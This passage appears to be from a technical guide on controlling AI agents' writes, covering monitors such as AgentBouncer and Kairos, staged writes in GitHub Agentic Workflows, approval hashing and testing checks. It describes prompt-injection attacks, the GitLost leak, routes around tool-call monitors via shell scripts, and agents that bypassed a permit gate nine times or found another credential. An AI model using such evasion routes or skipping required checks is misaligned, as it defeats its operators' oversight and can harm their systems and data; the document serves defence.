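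A correct monitor can also enforce an incomplete policy. The report policy that Shivakumar and colleagues tested required the email's text to come from the selection program but did not require the program's input to be the private report. An attacker's text could therefore go through the program and use up the permission meant for the report. A rule requiring that input would fix this, but the policy writer has to notice that it is needed.

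### Monitors that intercept system calls

A monitor at the tool call can inspect a tool's name and arguments but not what the tool does when it runs. Joos and Pradel built a tool called `validate_patch` whose call and output both look harmless. It checks a code change as advertised, then deletes a system file containing password hashes.

The paper's system, AgentBouncer, intercepts system calls, the requests any program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. The kernel pauses each request until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. The malicious tool can run and check the code change, but its attempt to delete the file fails with a permission error.

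A small command can produce a huge number of such requests, so AgentBouncer applies fixed rules first. A list of 60 patterns allows routine actions, such as running standard system programs. Everything else goes to a language model, which receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation and the request. The model judges whether the request is necessary and safe, and approval requires more certainty about safety when the need is unclear. AgentBouncer reuses the model's answers for the rest of the run.

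An average task led to 28,167 decisions, of which the model made 7.8. Without the fixed patterns and stored answers, the model would have had to make nearly all of them, taking more than 25 hours and costing about $13 per task.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 malicious goals with four ways of delivering them, which gave 340 attacks. An attack could come through the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script or a poisoned repository whose tests ran it. The agent worked on real GitHub issues at the same time. The results for AgentBouncer and the two tool-call monitors answer different questions, so the rows shouldn't be ranked against each other:

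| Monitor | Policy | What its users have to trust | Results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Datalog rules | Interception code, record of dependencies, policy engine, the policy itself | AgentDojo attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5% | Mean run rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds |
| Agenra | Its own language, with labels, origins and limits on use | Python code, tool declarations, scanners, human reviewers | Certified 21 of 21 revisions that kept existing tasks working and 0 of 30 that didn't | About 0.1 seconds to check a revision |
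| AgentBouncer | 60 fixed patterns, then a language model | Kernel, system programs, agent software, model provider, the user's good faith | Attacks fell from 99.4% to 10.6%, with tasks solved at 72.9% compared with 71.5% | Mean run rose by 47 seconds, from about 60 |

The 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer were mostly steps that aren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In 11 of the 17 categories, no attack succeeded. One weakness is that the model doesn't receive the content that a program writes to a file. In 5 of 20 attempts, the attacker added malicious code to a file that the shell runs at start-up, because adding a line to that file can be legitimate.

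### Fixed rules and model-based judges

Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without its language model, so it refused everything outside the 60 patterns. These fixed rules allowed so little that no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks because it couldn't write to the repository.

They compared several other defences on the same attacks, including model-based judges that approve or refuse each tool call:

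| Defence | How it decides | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tool calls that failed because of it | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules on the text of each call | 28.8% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard on each call | A model classifies the call as safe or unsafe | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
| Drift | Models compare each call with a plan | 83.5% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
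| AgentSentinel | A model judges events after they happen | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | Fixed patterns, then a model judges system calls | 10.6% | 0.25% | 72.9% |

Llama Guard, a safety classifier, did nearly as well as AgentBouncer against attacks. But it did so by refusing most calls of every kind, so the agent could hardly work. A team that reads only a classifier's detection rate could easily miss this. AgentSpec's fixed rules had a similar but smaller problem, since one of them refused every use of Python.

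AgentBouncer also blocked something in 3.4% of ordinary tool calls, but few of those calls failed. During attacks, the file it most often blocked unnecessarily was one that programs read to display user names. Programs that can't open it show a number instead and keep running.

These figures come from AgentBouncer's developers, who had to adapt some competing systems to their agent. Error rates also change with the model. When Joos and Pradel replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both the agent and the judge, the attack success rate fell to 7.7% and the share of ordinary calls refused fell to 0.35%.

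An attacker can try to persuade a model-based judge, but not a fixed rule. AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from its judge for this reason. The judge still needs the user's task, though, and a task copied from a public issue may contain an attacker's text. Attacks that altered the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks, though mostly in cases that weren't clearly harmful.

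For the payment team, a fixed rule is better wherever the forbidden action can be clearly described, such as changing an access policy. A model can handle cases that nobody could list beforehand, such as deciding whether a task requires editing a particular settings file. AgentBouncer supports both, because its fixed patterns can allow or refuse an action and the model can't override them.

### How small miss rates add up

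If a judge misses each harmful call with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful calls gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

| Miss rate | 10 harmful calls | 100 harmful calls | 1,000 harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Above 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |

Suppose the payment team's agents make 10,000 tool calls a month, ten of them harmful. If their judge misses 10.6% of harmful calls, the rate at which AgentBouncer missed whole attacks, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets through in a month. If the judge also interferes with 3.4% of ordinary calls, it would affect about 340 a month, and about 25 of those would fail.

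Misses may not be independent, though. A judge that overlooks one kind of attack will probably overlook it every time, so a hundred attempts of that kind could all succeed or all fail. AgentBouncer also reuses the judge's earlier answers, so an agent can't repeat exactly the same request until the judge happens to approve it. But the agent can vary the request, and a wrong approval lasts for the rest of the run. In one case, the judge approved reading a harmless file and extended that approval to the whole directory, which let a malicious tool read another file there.

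### Putting a bound on the risk

Fixed rules often depend on uncertain facts, such as whether a document contains personal data. A classifier might give one message a 45% chance of being sensitive and another a 25% chance. If the monitor treats anything below 50% as harmless, it will release an email that draws on both messages. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

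Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no. In their example, an agent redacts file *a*, combines it with file *b* and sends the result to an outside company. File *a* is sensitive with probability 0.9, file *b* with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

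But the redaction might fail on exactly the kind of data that *a* contains, and *b* might be sensitive only when the redaction works. In the worst case, the chance is

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3.

A monitor that blocks at 30% would release the file if it assumed independence and block it if it used the worst case. The danger of assuming independence is clearer when the same redaction program runs twice. The estimated failure rate would fall from 10% to 1%, but a program that missed a name the first time will usually miss it again.

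Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for large examples, so the system calculates an upper bound on it. If *R* is the worst-case risk, *R*′ the upper bound and *τ* the highest risk the team accepts, then

*R* ≤ *R*′, so *R*′ ≤ *τ* implies *R* ≤ *τ*.

The monitor may block actions that are within the risk limit, but it won't release one that exceeds it, provided the input probabilities are right. In tests on 197 command-line runs and 377 other agent runs, it caught every action above the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. Its calculation took 0.2–0.3 seconds on average. A monitor that assumed independence caught only 60–70% of the violations in the command-line runs.

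Those results test the calculation, not the classifiers, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifiers' probabilities at random. They also left out the most complex runs, for which they couldn't compute the exact answer. They assume that an attacker can't influence how often a classifier or redaction program fails. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads messages from strangers, who could write a message to mislead the classifier.

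The bound also becomes less useful as a run gets longer. A redaction program that made no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. If an agent combines ten sensitive files that it redacted separately, the worst-case risk is 30%, and with 34 files it reaches 100%. The monitor then has to block the action even if every redaction worked, or refer it to a person, who may start approving such requests without reading them.

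### Routes around the monitor

All these guarantees apply only to actions that pass through the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee requires this and an accurate record of events. Suppose the support agent also has a shell. After the monitor blocks its public comment, the agent writes a script that posts the same comment through the tracker's API. A tool-call monitor receives only the command that starts the script, so it never computes the state (1, 1) or applies the policy.

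| Route to the public tracker | Tool-call monitor | System-call monitor with a network proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for posting comments | Has the full call | Has the resulting request |
| A script started from the shell | Has only the command | Has the resulting request |
| A tool that secretly posts something | Has only the advertised call | Has the resulting request |
| A second credential, used on the same machine | Depends on the program that uses it | Has the resulting request |
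| A pipeline that runs on another machine | Nothing, unless it intercepts the push that starts it | Only the push that starts it |

FORGE narrows the gap by also intercepting requests from two common Python libraries for web access. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not intercept programs that open a network connection in another way, and they suggest adding interception code for each further channel. That works for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but not for one with a shell.

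In the AgentDojo tests, some attacks still took effect after FORGE blocked the forbidden calls. These attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check. Agenra has a similar limit, since it protects its internal records from ordinary calls but not from arbitrary Python code running in the same process.

AgentBouncer isolates the tools and monitors their system calls. The tools run in a container, separate from the monitor, so they can't switch the monitor off. The kernel lets their programs connect to the outside only through a proxy, which decrypts web traffic to obtain the address and content of each request. The judge should therefore be able to distinguish a push to main from a push to a working branch if the agent pushes over HTTPS. For other kinds of connection, the judge receives only the destination.

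Besides adding 47 seconds per task, this coverage requires the proxy to handle passwords and customer data in readable form. The content of requests that need a judgment also goes to the model provider, which the team has to trust with it. AgentBouncer allows every connection to the machine's own address, on the assumption that such traffic stays on the machine. That is true in a sealed container, but on a developer's laptop with a tunnel open to the production database, a local connection could reach production.

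A monitor on the agent's machine cannot control how a credential is used once the agent passes it to a program running elsewhere. The strongest remedy is to keep the credential out of the agent's reach, as the proxies described earlier do. FORGE can do this by approving a request first and then adding the credential to it.

Some effects also occur after the monitor finishes. Joos and Pradel note that code that a later CI job runs may look harmless when the agent writes it. A monitor could approve an edit to a workflow file as part of the task, but the payment team's push ruleset would still block it.

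## Staging writes and applying them with separate authority

With staged writes, such as merge requests, the agent can only read state and record proposed changes. After it finishes, a program or a person checks the changes together, and a separate component with write permission applies the ones that pass. A monitor, by contrast, has to decide on each call while the agent waits, so a person can rarely make the decision, and it can't take the agent's later steps into account.

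Staging creates a review point in systems that have no merge requests. Suppose the payment team's agent tries to remove old test accounts from the production database. If its login allows deletion, the command takes effect at once. If it has a read-only login and a tool that adds deletion requests to a queue, a reviewer can check each request against the live data and reject any mistaken ones before they run.

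The arrangement fails if the agent can find another credential that allows writing, as the PocketOS agent did. The component that applies the proposals also needs protection, because it has write permission and reads text written by an agent that a stranger may have misled. It should accept only fixed fields, such as an account number, and never run any part of a proposal as a command.

### How GitHub keeps write permission away from the agent

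GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, runs agents inside GitHub Actions. A team describes a task in a text file that starts with settings, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, explains that programs in an Actions job normally share one trust domain, so an agent there could read other programs' tokens. GitHub designed the system on the assumption that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has.

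The agent therefore runs in its own container behind a firewall. Separate containers hold the credentials for its tools and its language model, much like the credential proxies described earlier. The agent still needs the compilers and scripts on the host machine, so GitHub gives it a read-only view of the host's files and covers selected paths with empty directories. A secret in a path that GitHub didn't cover would presumably stay readable.

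The agent can read GitHub while it works, but it can only propose changes. It gets one tool for each type of change the team permits, such as opening a pull request or posting a comment. A recording server checks that each call has the right fields and appends it to a file. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission processes the file.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) is a working draft, and its current version dates from 1 October. It requires the write job to take these steps, in this order, before it calls GitHub's API:

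1. Check that the operation has the required fields and types.
2. Count the operations of each type and compare the count with the team's limit.
3. Clean the text by removing harmful links, embedded commands and strings that look like credentials.
4. Remove links to domains outside the team's list, if it has one.
5. Refuse to write to any other repository unless the team has listed it by its exact name.
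6. Replace temporary identifiers with real ones. For example, the agent can refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet by a placeholder.

Exceeding a limit cancels the whole batch, so an agent that proposes six issues when the limit is five creates none. Other failures stop only the affected operation.

The specification is inconsistent about the recording server. Its diagram shows the server with no access to GitHub's API, but its list of threats describes a server that holds a GitHub token and runs Git commands in directories the agent can write to. An agent could plant a Git configuration file there that names a different repository or contains a command for Git to run. GitHub's countermeasures include checking a list of expected directories first and reading the file only with a command that doesn't run hooks. A team building its own system would do better to keep the token out of the recording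 server.

### One merge request from start to finish

Suppose the payment team permits one merge request per run, and the nightly build fails because a function in `fees.py` rounds a fee the wrong way. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* and the specification together describe what happens next:

1. The agent starts with a token that can only read. It finds the fault, corrects the file and commits the correction to a local branch.
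2. It calls the tool for creating a merge request, with a title and a description. The recording server saves the call and replies "success", although nothing on GitHub has changed.
3. The agent's job exports its commits as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. It uploads the patch and the recorded call to GitHub's storage and ends.
4. A detection job examines both for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
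5. If the detection job finds nothing, the write job starts and runs the six checks. By default, GitHub also refuses patches that touch more than 100 files or exceed 1,024 kilobytes.
6. The write job fetches the latest version of main, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens a draft merge request.
7. Omar reads the change, and the server's rules for main decide whether he can merge it.

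Merge requests created this way don't start CI by default. The payment team's ruleset requires a passing test, so the merge would stay blocked unless the team gave the workflow a second token to push an empty commit, which starts the tests. The team should also be careful about which other operations it permits, because GitHub lets a workflow submit reviews, including approvals. GitHub recommends limiting the agent to comments.

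In the team's original incident, the agent changed a version number. If that number had been in `requirements.txt`, which lists the packages a Python program needs, GitHub would have refused the patch. By default, GitHub protects such lists, workflow files, the code-owners file, the agent's own instruction files and any top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. The team can instead have GitHub open an issue asking a person to apply or reject the change. That would at least have drawn the colleague's attention to the new version, which had a known security flaw.

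According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the write job doesn't run if the detection job finds a threat or fails. But by default the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, so it has the weaknesses already described for agents that review other agents' code.

Teams can add fixed scanners to the detection job, but they should test any they copy. One of GitHub's examples sends the proposal to Llama Guard and then checks whether the output contains the string "safe". Because "unsafe" also contains that string, the step would never block a proposal that Llama Guard had labeled unsafe.

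### GitLost: a permitted comment with private contents

In July 2026, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, showed that a workflow of this kind could leak private data. Levi's *GitLost* reports that an outsider could post an issue in an organization's public repository and get the agent to disclose data from the organization's private ones. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reports that in the demonstration, the agent published a private repository's README file as a comment on the issue.

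Staging controls what an agent writes, and this agent was allowed to post its comment. One comment is within a normal limit, and a README file may contain nothing that looks like a password or a harmful link. The leak was possible because the agent could read private repositories, followed a stranger's text and could post where the stranger could read. Expert Insights attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that attackers could bypass with the right wording.

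Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. Noma's recommendations, listed in IT Magazine's *GitLost*, include giving agents the minimum access and restricting what they may post in public. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the researchers believe no code change can fix the problem and that GitHub had yet to document the problem. The researchers are probably right that no patch will make a language model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions. But a team can prevent this leak by giving the agent a token that can read only the public repository.

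GitHub's October specification treats private-to-public exposure as a separate threat. By default, it restricts what private workflows can send to public places. A team can opt out, but in strict mode the compiler rejects the opt-out. In March, GitHub had already promised controls based on visibility, so these restrictions may not be a response to Noma. The specification's description of the threat doesn't make clear whether a "private workflow" includes one that runs in a public repository and can read private ones, as the workflow in Noma's demonstration did.

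Staging makes such a leak easier to stop, because the comment stays in a file until the run ends. The write job could refuse every public comment from a run that had read private data, or hold it for a person to review. This applies the support agent's policy from the previous section once, to the complete record of the run.

### When the applied change isn't the approved one

A change takes effect some time after it is checked. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The gap may last milliseconds for a monitor, but staging can stretch it to hours or days if a person has to approve the change.

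Suppose the payment team's queue identifies each request by a number:

- At 10:00 the agent submits request 318, which deletes every account with the status `test`. A preview lists 12 accounts.
- At 10:15 Ines checks the 12 accounts and approves request 318.
- At 10:20 the agent notices some old accounts with the status `inactive` and edits request 318 to include them.
- At 11:00 the program that applies approved requests looks up number 318, finds Ines's approval, and deletes the 12 test accounts and 4,000 inactive customers.

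Nobody attacked the system. Ines approved the contents of the request, but the queue recorded her approval under its number.

To fix this, the queue stores a hash of the exact request when Ines approves it. The applying program recomputes the hash and refuses the request if the two differ, as they would after the agent's edit. The queue needs one standard format for requests, because otherwise the same request with its fields in a different order would have a different hash.

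A hash of the request doesn't cover the data it acts on. Suppose the agent doesn't change the request, but at 10:40 an import script marks 300 real customers as `test` by mistake. The request still has the same hash, but it now deletes 312 accounts. The approval also has to record the state that Ines examined, for example the 12 account numbers and each row's version number, which increases whenever the row changes.

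The reason for a change can also disappear while the request and the rows stay the same. Suppose the applying program is down for a week, and meanwhile an auditor asks the team to keep all its records. If approvals expire after an hour, the earlier approval would no longer be valid when the program restarts.

Let *h* be the approved hash, *v* the recorded versions and *e* the expiry time. The program may apply request *x* in state *s* at time *t* only if

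*H*(*x*) = *h*, *V*(*s*) = *v* and *t* < *e*,

where *H* computes the hash and *V* reads the versions of the rows that the request would affect. The four kinds of approval would have these results:

| Event after approval | Request number only | With a hash | With a hash and prior state | With a hash, prior state and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds inactive customers | 4,012 accounts deleted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
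| An import relabels 300 customers | 312 deleted | 312 deleted | Refused | Refused |
| An auditor's request arrives during a week's delay | 12 deleted | 12 deleted | 12 deleted | Refused |

The program has to run these tests and the deletion in a single database transaction that prevents other writers from changing the test results. Otherwise, the import script could run between the tests and the deletion. The same transaction should mark the approval as used so that a retry can't apply it again.

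Git provides some of this automatically. A commit's hash covers its contents and history, and the settings that dismiss stale approvals rely on comparing versions. GitHub's write job allows the prior state to have changed. If main has moved since the agent started, the job tries to merge the patch into the newer version. If the two conflict, it bases the branch on the older commit and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. This is reasonable because the result is a draft that still has to pass review and tests. No such checks follow an account deletion, so the program that applies it should refuse any mismatch.

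### Execution grants

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang et al., September 2026) proposes a general form of such an approval. Its lead authors work for a security company. The design evaluates one fully specified action, such as a transfer with its exact amount and recipient, because what the agent finally submits can differ from a plan or an earlier request.

A decision program checks the action against a record of the user's intent, two policies and the evidence those policies require. The organization's root policy sets the minimum requirements, and an operational policy can add to them but can't weaken them. A requirement isn't met if its evidence is missing, expired or contradictory.

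If the program allows the action, it produces a record that ties the decision to the exact action, policies and evidence. The record gives no permission to act, but a separate issuer can use it to create an execution grant, which authorizes only that action. The grant ends when it is used, expires or is revoked, and the component that accepts it must check the current conditions again.

For request 318, Ines's approval would be one piece of evidence, and the versions of the 12 rows would be part of the conditions. If the import script relabelled customers after the issuer created the grant, the second check should reject it.

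Wu and colleagues tested a small program for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent it 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they tried to use and revoke a grant at the same moment, and every trial ended in a valid state. The program kept its grants in memory, so the tests don't cover a payment whose confirmation gets lost on the network. Wu and colleagues also state that their rules can't establish that the user's intent was recorded correctly, that the evidence is true or that the grant is the only way to cause the effect.

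### How Kairos holds effects until it can judge them

Even an exact description of an action may not reveal whether it is harmful. *Kairos* (October 2026) gives the example of an agent following an online guide to setting up a repository, where one step is to install a Git hook. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so a monitor that has to decide immediately must either block ordinary setup work or risk allowing a malicious hook.

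Kairos puts the new hook on hold and lets the agent continue as if the hook were installed. When the agent next makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy forbids this, so Kairos can discard the hook before it reaches the real repository.

The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and all its file changes and network traffic have to pass through Kairos, whether they come from a tool or from a script the agent wrote. Kairos decides most cases using a written policy. It blocks anything an explicit rule forbids, and releases an effect if details such as the recipient come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go there. It leaves everything else to a judge, which can be a language model or a person. The judge can't overrule a refusal under the policy.

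How long Kairos can hold an effect depends on what the agent needs in return:

| Effect | How Kairos holds it | When it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file in the working directory | Changes a copy that only the agent can access | Before the change reaches the real directory |
| A request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a comment | Delays the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply | Before anything based on the stand-in leaves the machine |
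| A request that fetches something, such as a web page | Cannot hold it, because the agent needs the contents | Before sending it |

Fetching a page needs a decision too, because the address can contain stolen data.

The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time. If another effect needs to be held, the judge has to decide on the earlier group first, perhaps before the decisive evidence has appeared. When the judge refuses a group, Kairos discards its files and requests. It can't erase the agent's memory of them, so it sends a notice to keep the agent from continuing as though the changes had succeeded.

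*Kairos* reports tests on three prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. In AgentDyn, the agent finds out what to do next as it goes along. In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed without a defence | Ordinary tasks completed with Kairos |
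|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

To test what deferral adds, the researchers also ran a strict version on AgentDojo that refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. About as many attacks succeeded as with deferral, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. This suggests that the policy itself stops most attacks, and that holding and judging the doubtful effects lets legitimate work continue. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's program before the agent reads any untrusted content, allowed only 0.2% of attacks, but its agent completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks.

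The results were weaker when an attack interrupted open-ended work. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% without a defence to 37.1% with Kairos. Later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The adaptive attacks that succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks that told the agent to follow a document's instructions. The judge, which was also a language model, treated the document's requests as the user's own.

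These figures measure the decisions more than the barrier around the agent. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter instead of running the attacks inside the virtual machine. They ran each configuration once, on models that are now old. They took the undefended results for AgentDyn and AutoDojo from those benchmarks' publications.

### Latency, conflicts and actions that nobody can simulate

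Holding effects on the agent's machine adds little delay. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request. Consulting the judge raised the number of tokens by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. In GitHub's design, nothing appears until the agent has finished and two more jobs have run, and human approval can add hours. This delay is too long for an agent that restarts a crashed service at night. A restart also leaves little to review, so a narrow permission to restart that one service makes more sense than a queue.

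Recording the expected prior state causes refusals when the data changes often. If changes to the recorded data arrive at random, *λ* of them per hour on average, and approval takes *t* hours, the probability that the approval is out of date when the program tries to use it is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*).

Suppose Ines takes an hour and a half to approve a request. If the queue records the version of the whole accounts table, which changes twice an hour, 95% of approvals will be out of date and refused. If it records only the versions of the 12 test accounts, which together change about once every 50 hours, 3% will be. Recording less reduces refusals, but the check can miss a relevant change, such as a new payment by one of the 12 accounts if the database stores payments in another table.

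Staged changes can also conflict with each other. Suppose two support agents each propose a 30-euro refund on the same payment, which has a refund limit of 50 euros. Each proposal passes the check while nothing has been refunded, but together they come to 60 euros. The applying program has to check the limit again for each refund, as the team's `issue_refund` procedure does. The agent that proposed the second refund also has to learn that it failed.

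A run may propose several changes that belong together, and some may fail after others have taken effect. If GitHub's write job can't push the agent's code, it cancels the run's remaining outputs, so a comment announcing the fix shouldn't appear without the fix. A database transaction can apply either all of a group of changes or none of them, but no such transaction covers a database, a payment provider and an email server together.

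Actions are hardest to stage when nobody can predict their results. GitHub has a preview mode that shows what a workflow would write without writing it, and a team can try a deletion on a copy of its database. A preview of a refund, however, shows the amount and the recipient but not whether the bank will accept the payment. An agent can use a placeholder for a new issue's number but not for the bank's answer, so it has to wait if its next step depends on that answer. A change to a table's structure may take two seconds on a copy but block a busy production table for minutes. Reviewers have to judge such actions from their parameters, which is easier if the team has limited the amount, the number of recipients or the time the command may run.

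## Testing the checks and handling failures and emergencies

The surest way to test whether a rule blocks a change is to attempt the change. A rule can look correct on a settings page and still fail to block it, perhaps because the agent's role is on a bypass list or because another interface doesn't enforce the rule.

### Attempting each forbidden change

Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on practice at Google, recommend writing down what each kind of user should and shouldn't be able to do, trying it, and comparing the results with what they expected. The owner of a protected system can do this for an agent, one write path at a time:

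1. Take a path from the inventory and choose a forbidden change that would do no harm if it succeeded.
2. On the machine where the agent runs, use the agent's real credentials to make a similar change that the agent is allowed to make. This should succeed.
3. Attempt the forbidden change with the same credentials.
4. Read the protected state from another account and confirm that it hasn't changed.
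5. Find the log entry and confirm that it shows the agent's account and the refusal.

The permitted change in step 2 is a control, because a push can also fail when the token has expired or the network is down, and either failure could be mistaken for a refusal. Without the log entry, nobody would notice an agent trying the same path a hundred times. arc42, a project that publishes guidance for software architects, likewise asks for both a denial and a searchable log entry.

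For the payment team, some of the tests could look like this:

| Write path | Harmless attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Push to main | Push an empty commit, which changes no files | Rejected by the ruleset |
| "Update a reference" API call | Point main at the same empty commit | Rejected by the ruleset |
| Release tag | Tag the commit that is already in production | Rejected by the ruleset |
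| SQL on the payments table | `UPDATE pay.payments SET refunded = 0 WHERE false` | "Permission denied" |
| Deleting the `ledger` disk claim | Send the deletion as a dry run | Rejected by the webhook |
| Deleting a cloud database | Try to delete an empty decoy in the production account | Denied by the organization's policy |

If the tag rule is broken, the third attempt starts the release pipeline, but customers only get the version they already have. PostgreSQL checks permissions even when a command matches no rows, so the SQL attempt fails for a role without permission and changes nothing for a role with it. In a dry run, Kubernetes puts a request through admission control without carrying it out.

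A decoy tests only the protections it shares with the real resource. The organization's deny policy covers both the decoy database and the real one, but somebody has to check deletion protection on the real one.

A person or a fixed script should run these tests, because an agent asked to attempt a forbidden push may decline, which leaves main unchanged even if the rule is broken. One attempt per path is usually enough to test a fixed rule, but a model-based judge needs many because its answers vary.

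The team should repeat the tests after every change to a role, rule or tool. It should also run them on a schedule, because a provider can change an interface even when the team has changed nothing. Google's guidance on resilient systems similarly recommends continuing to check that forbidden operations fail.

### Trial modes

A new rule may block work that nobody thought of, so some systems let a team test it before enforcing it. When a GitHub ruleset has the status "Evaluate", GitHub doesn't enforce it, but records which actions would have broken its rules on the "Rule Insights" page. After a week or two, the team can review the list, fix the jobs that need another route, and change the status to "Active".

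During the trial, the rule doesn't block anything. If an agent pushes straight to main, GitHub records a violation but still accepts the push. A trial is easy to forget because the ruleset exists, has the right conditions and produces reports, so it should have an end date and a named person who activates the rule. A refusal test also reveals a forgotten trial, because the forbidden push succeeds. GitHub's record of a push can list each rule with its enforcement status, so a script can check that the rule was active.

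A small rollout can also limit disruption. For webhooks that alter requests, Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends starting in a test namespace with the failure policy set to `Ignore`, then extending the webhook to other namespaces. Unlike a rule in trial mode, the webhook takes effect in the test namespace from the start. A webhook that protects data isn't fully rolled out until it covers production and its failure policy is `Fail`.

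### When a check can't run

Suppose the payment company's agents make 2,000 writes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and a checking program that has to approve each one is available 99.9% of the time. On average,

2,000 × 0.001 = 2

writes a day arrive while the checker is down. If the system fails open, it applies them unchecked. If it fails closed, it refuses them.

A checker that is down 0.1% of the time is unavailable for 8.76 hours a year, which affects about 730 writes, or two a day on average. If all that downtime comes in a single outage, failing open lets about 730 unchecked writes through in a row, while failing closed stops the agents for a working day. Failing closed also refuses more writes with each added checker. If every write must pass three independent checkers with the same availability, about six writes a day will meet at least one that is down.

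The better choice depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *h* be the share of writes that the check would have refused, *D* the damage from one of those and *C* the cost of delaying a good write. Failing closed is cheaper when

*h* × *D* > (1 − *h*) × *C*, or *h* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If delaying a good write costs 10 euros and a bad write to the payments table costs 20,000, failing closed is cheaper when more than about one write in 2,000 is bad. If a bad write costs only 100 euros because a script can undo it, failing closed is cheaper only when more than about one in eleven is bad.

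This calculation assumes that outages are independent of the writes. That is wrong if the agent can stop the checker, as with the Kubernetes webhook. An agent that keeps retrying after an error might also overload the checker without trying to bypass it.

Some teams fail open, which means they let changes through when a check is unavailable, and look for bad changes afterwards. Gatekeeper, a program that enforces policies on Kubernetes clusters, does this by default. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* explains that a later audit should find any invalid resources that got in during an outage. This works for a bad setting, which can still be corrected, but an audit can't restore a deleted disk claim.

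Failing closed can also prevent a system from repairing itself. In Open Policy Agent's example, somebody deletes every machine in a cluster, including those that run Gatekeeper. Adding a machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't run without a machine. An administrator can fix this by deleting the configuration for Gatekeeper's webhook, because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to that configuration through webhooks. The administrator may first have to stop any program that automatically restores the configuration.

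Kubernetes (2022) suggests a middle course in which critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open. Another option is what Google calls a change budget, which lets automation make a limited number of changes before a person has to raise the limit or decide differently. While its checker is down, the payment team could let an agent make up to 20 easily reversible changes and refuse everything else.

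Whatever the team chooses, someone should find out when a check didn't run. Brainchurts' *Putting an AI Reviewer in the Merge Gate*, a developer's account of using a model to review code, warns that treating a review that didn't run as a pass lets code skip review without anyone noticing. It recommends marking the merge request as unreviewed, alerting a person and blocking the merge.

### Meiklejohn's permit gate

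Most of these problems occurred in one small project. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes three weeks of building a gate to slow down the agents that write Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during live concerts. Each merge request needed a permit file that listed the change's scope and risk and pointed to a second file with evidence that tests had passed. CI checked the permit, and the agents' instruction file included a warning in bold not to treat it as optional paperwork.

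Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times, and all nine changes were merged into main. In the first case, the agent read and acknowledged the rule, then opened a merge request without a permit. Meiklejohn added to the instructions. When that didn't work, he added a Git hook that blocked pushes without a permit, but somebody had to install it separately in every copy of the repository. He then added a tool to install the hook's installer. Agents opened three more merge requests with missing or faulty permits. Some permits passed locally but failed in CI because the hook checked the files on disk instead of the commits being pushed.

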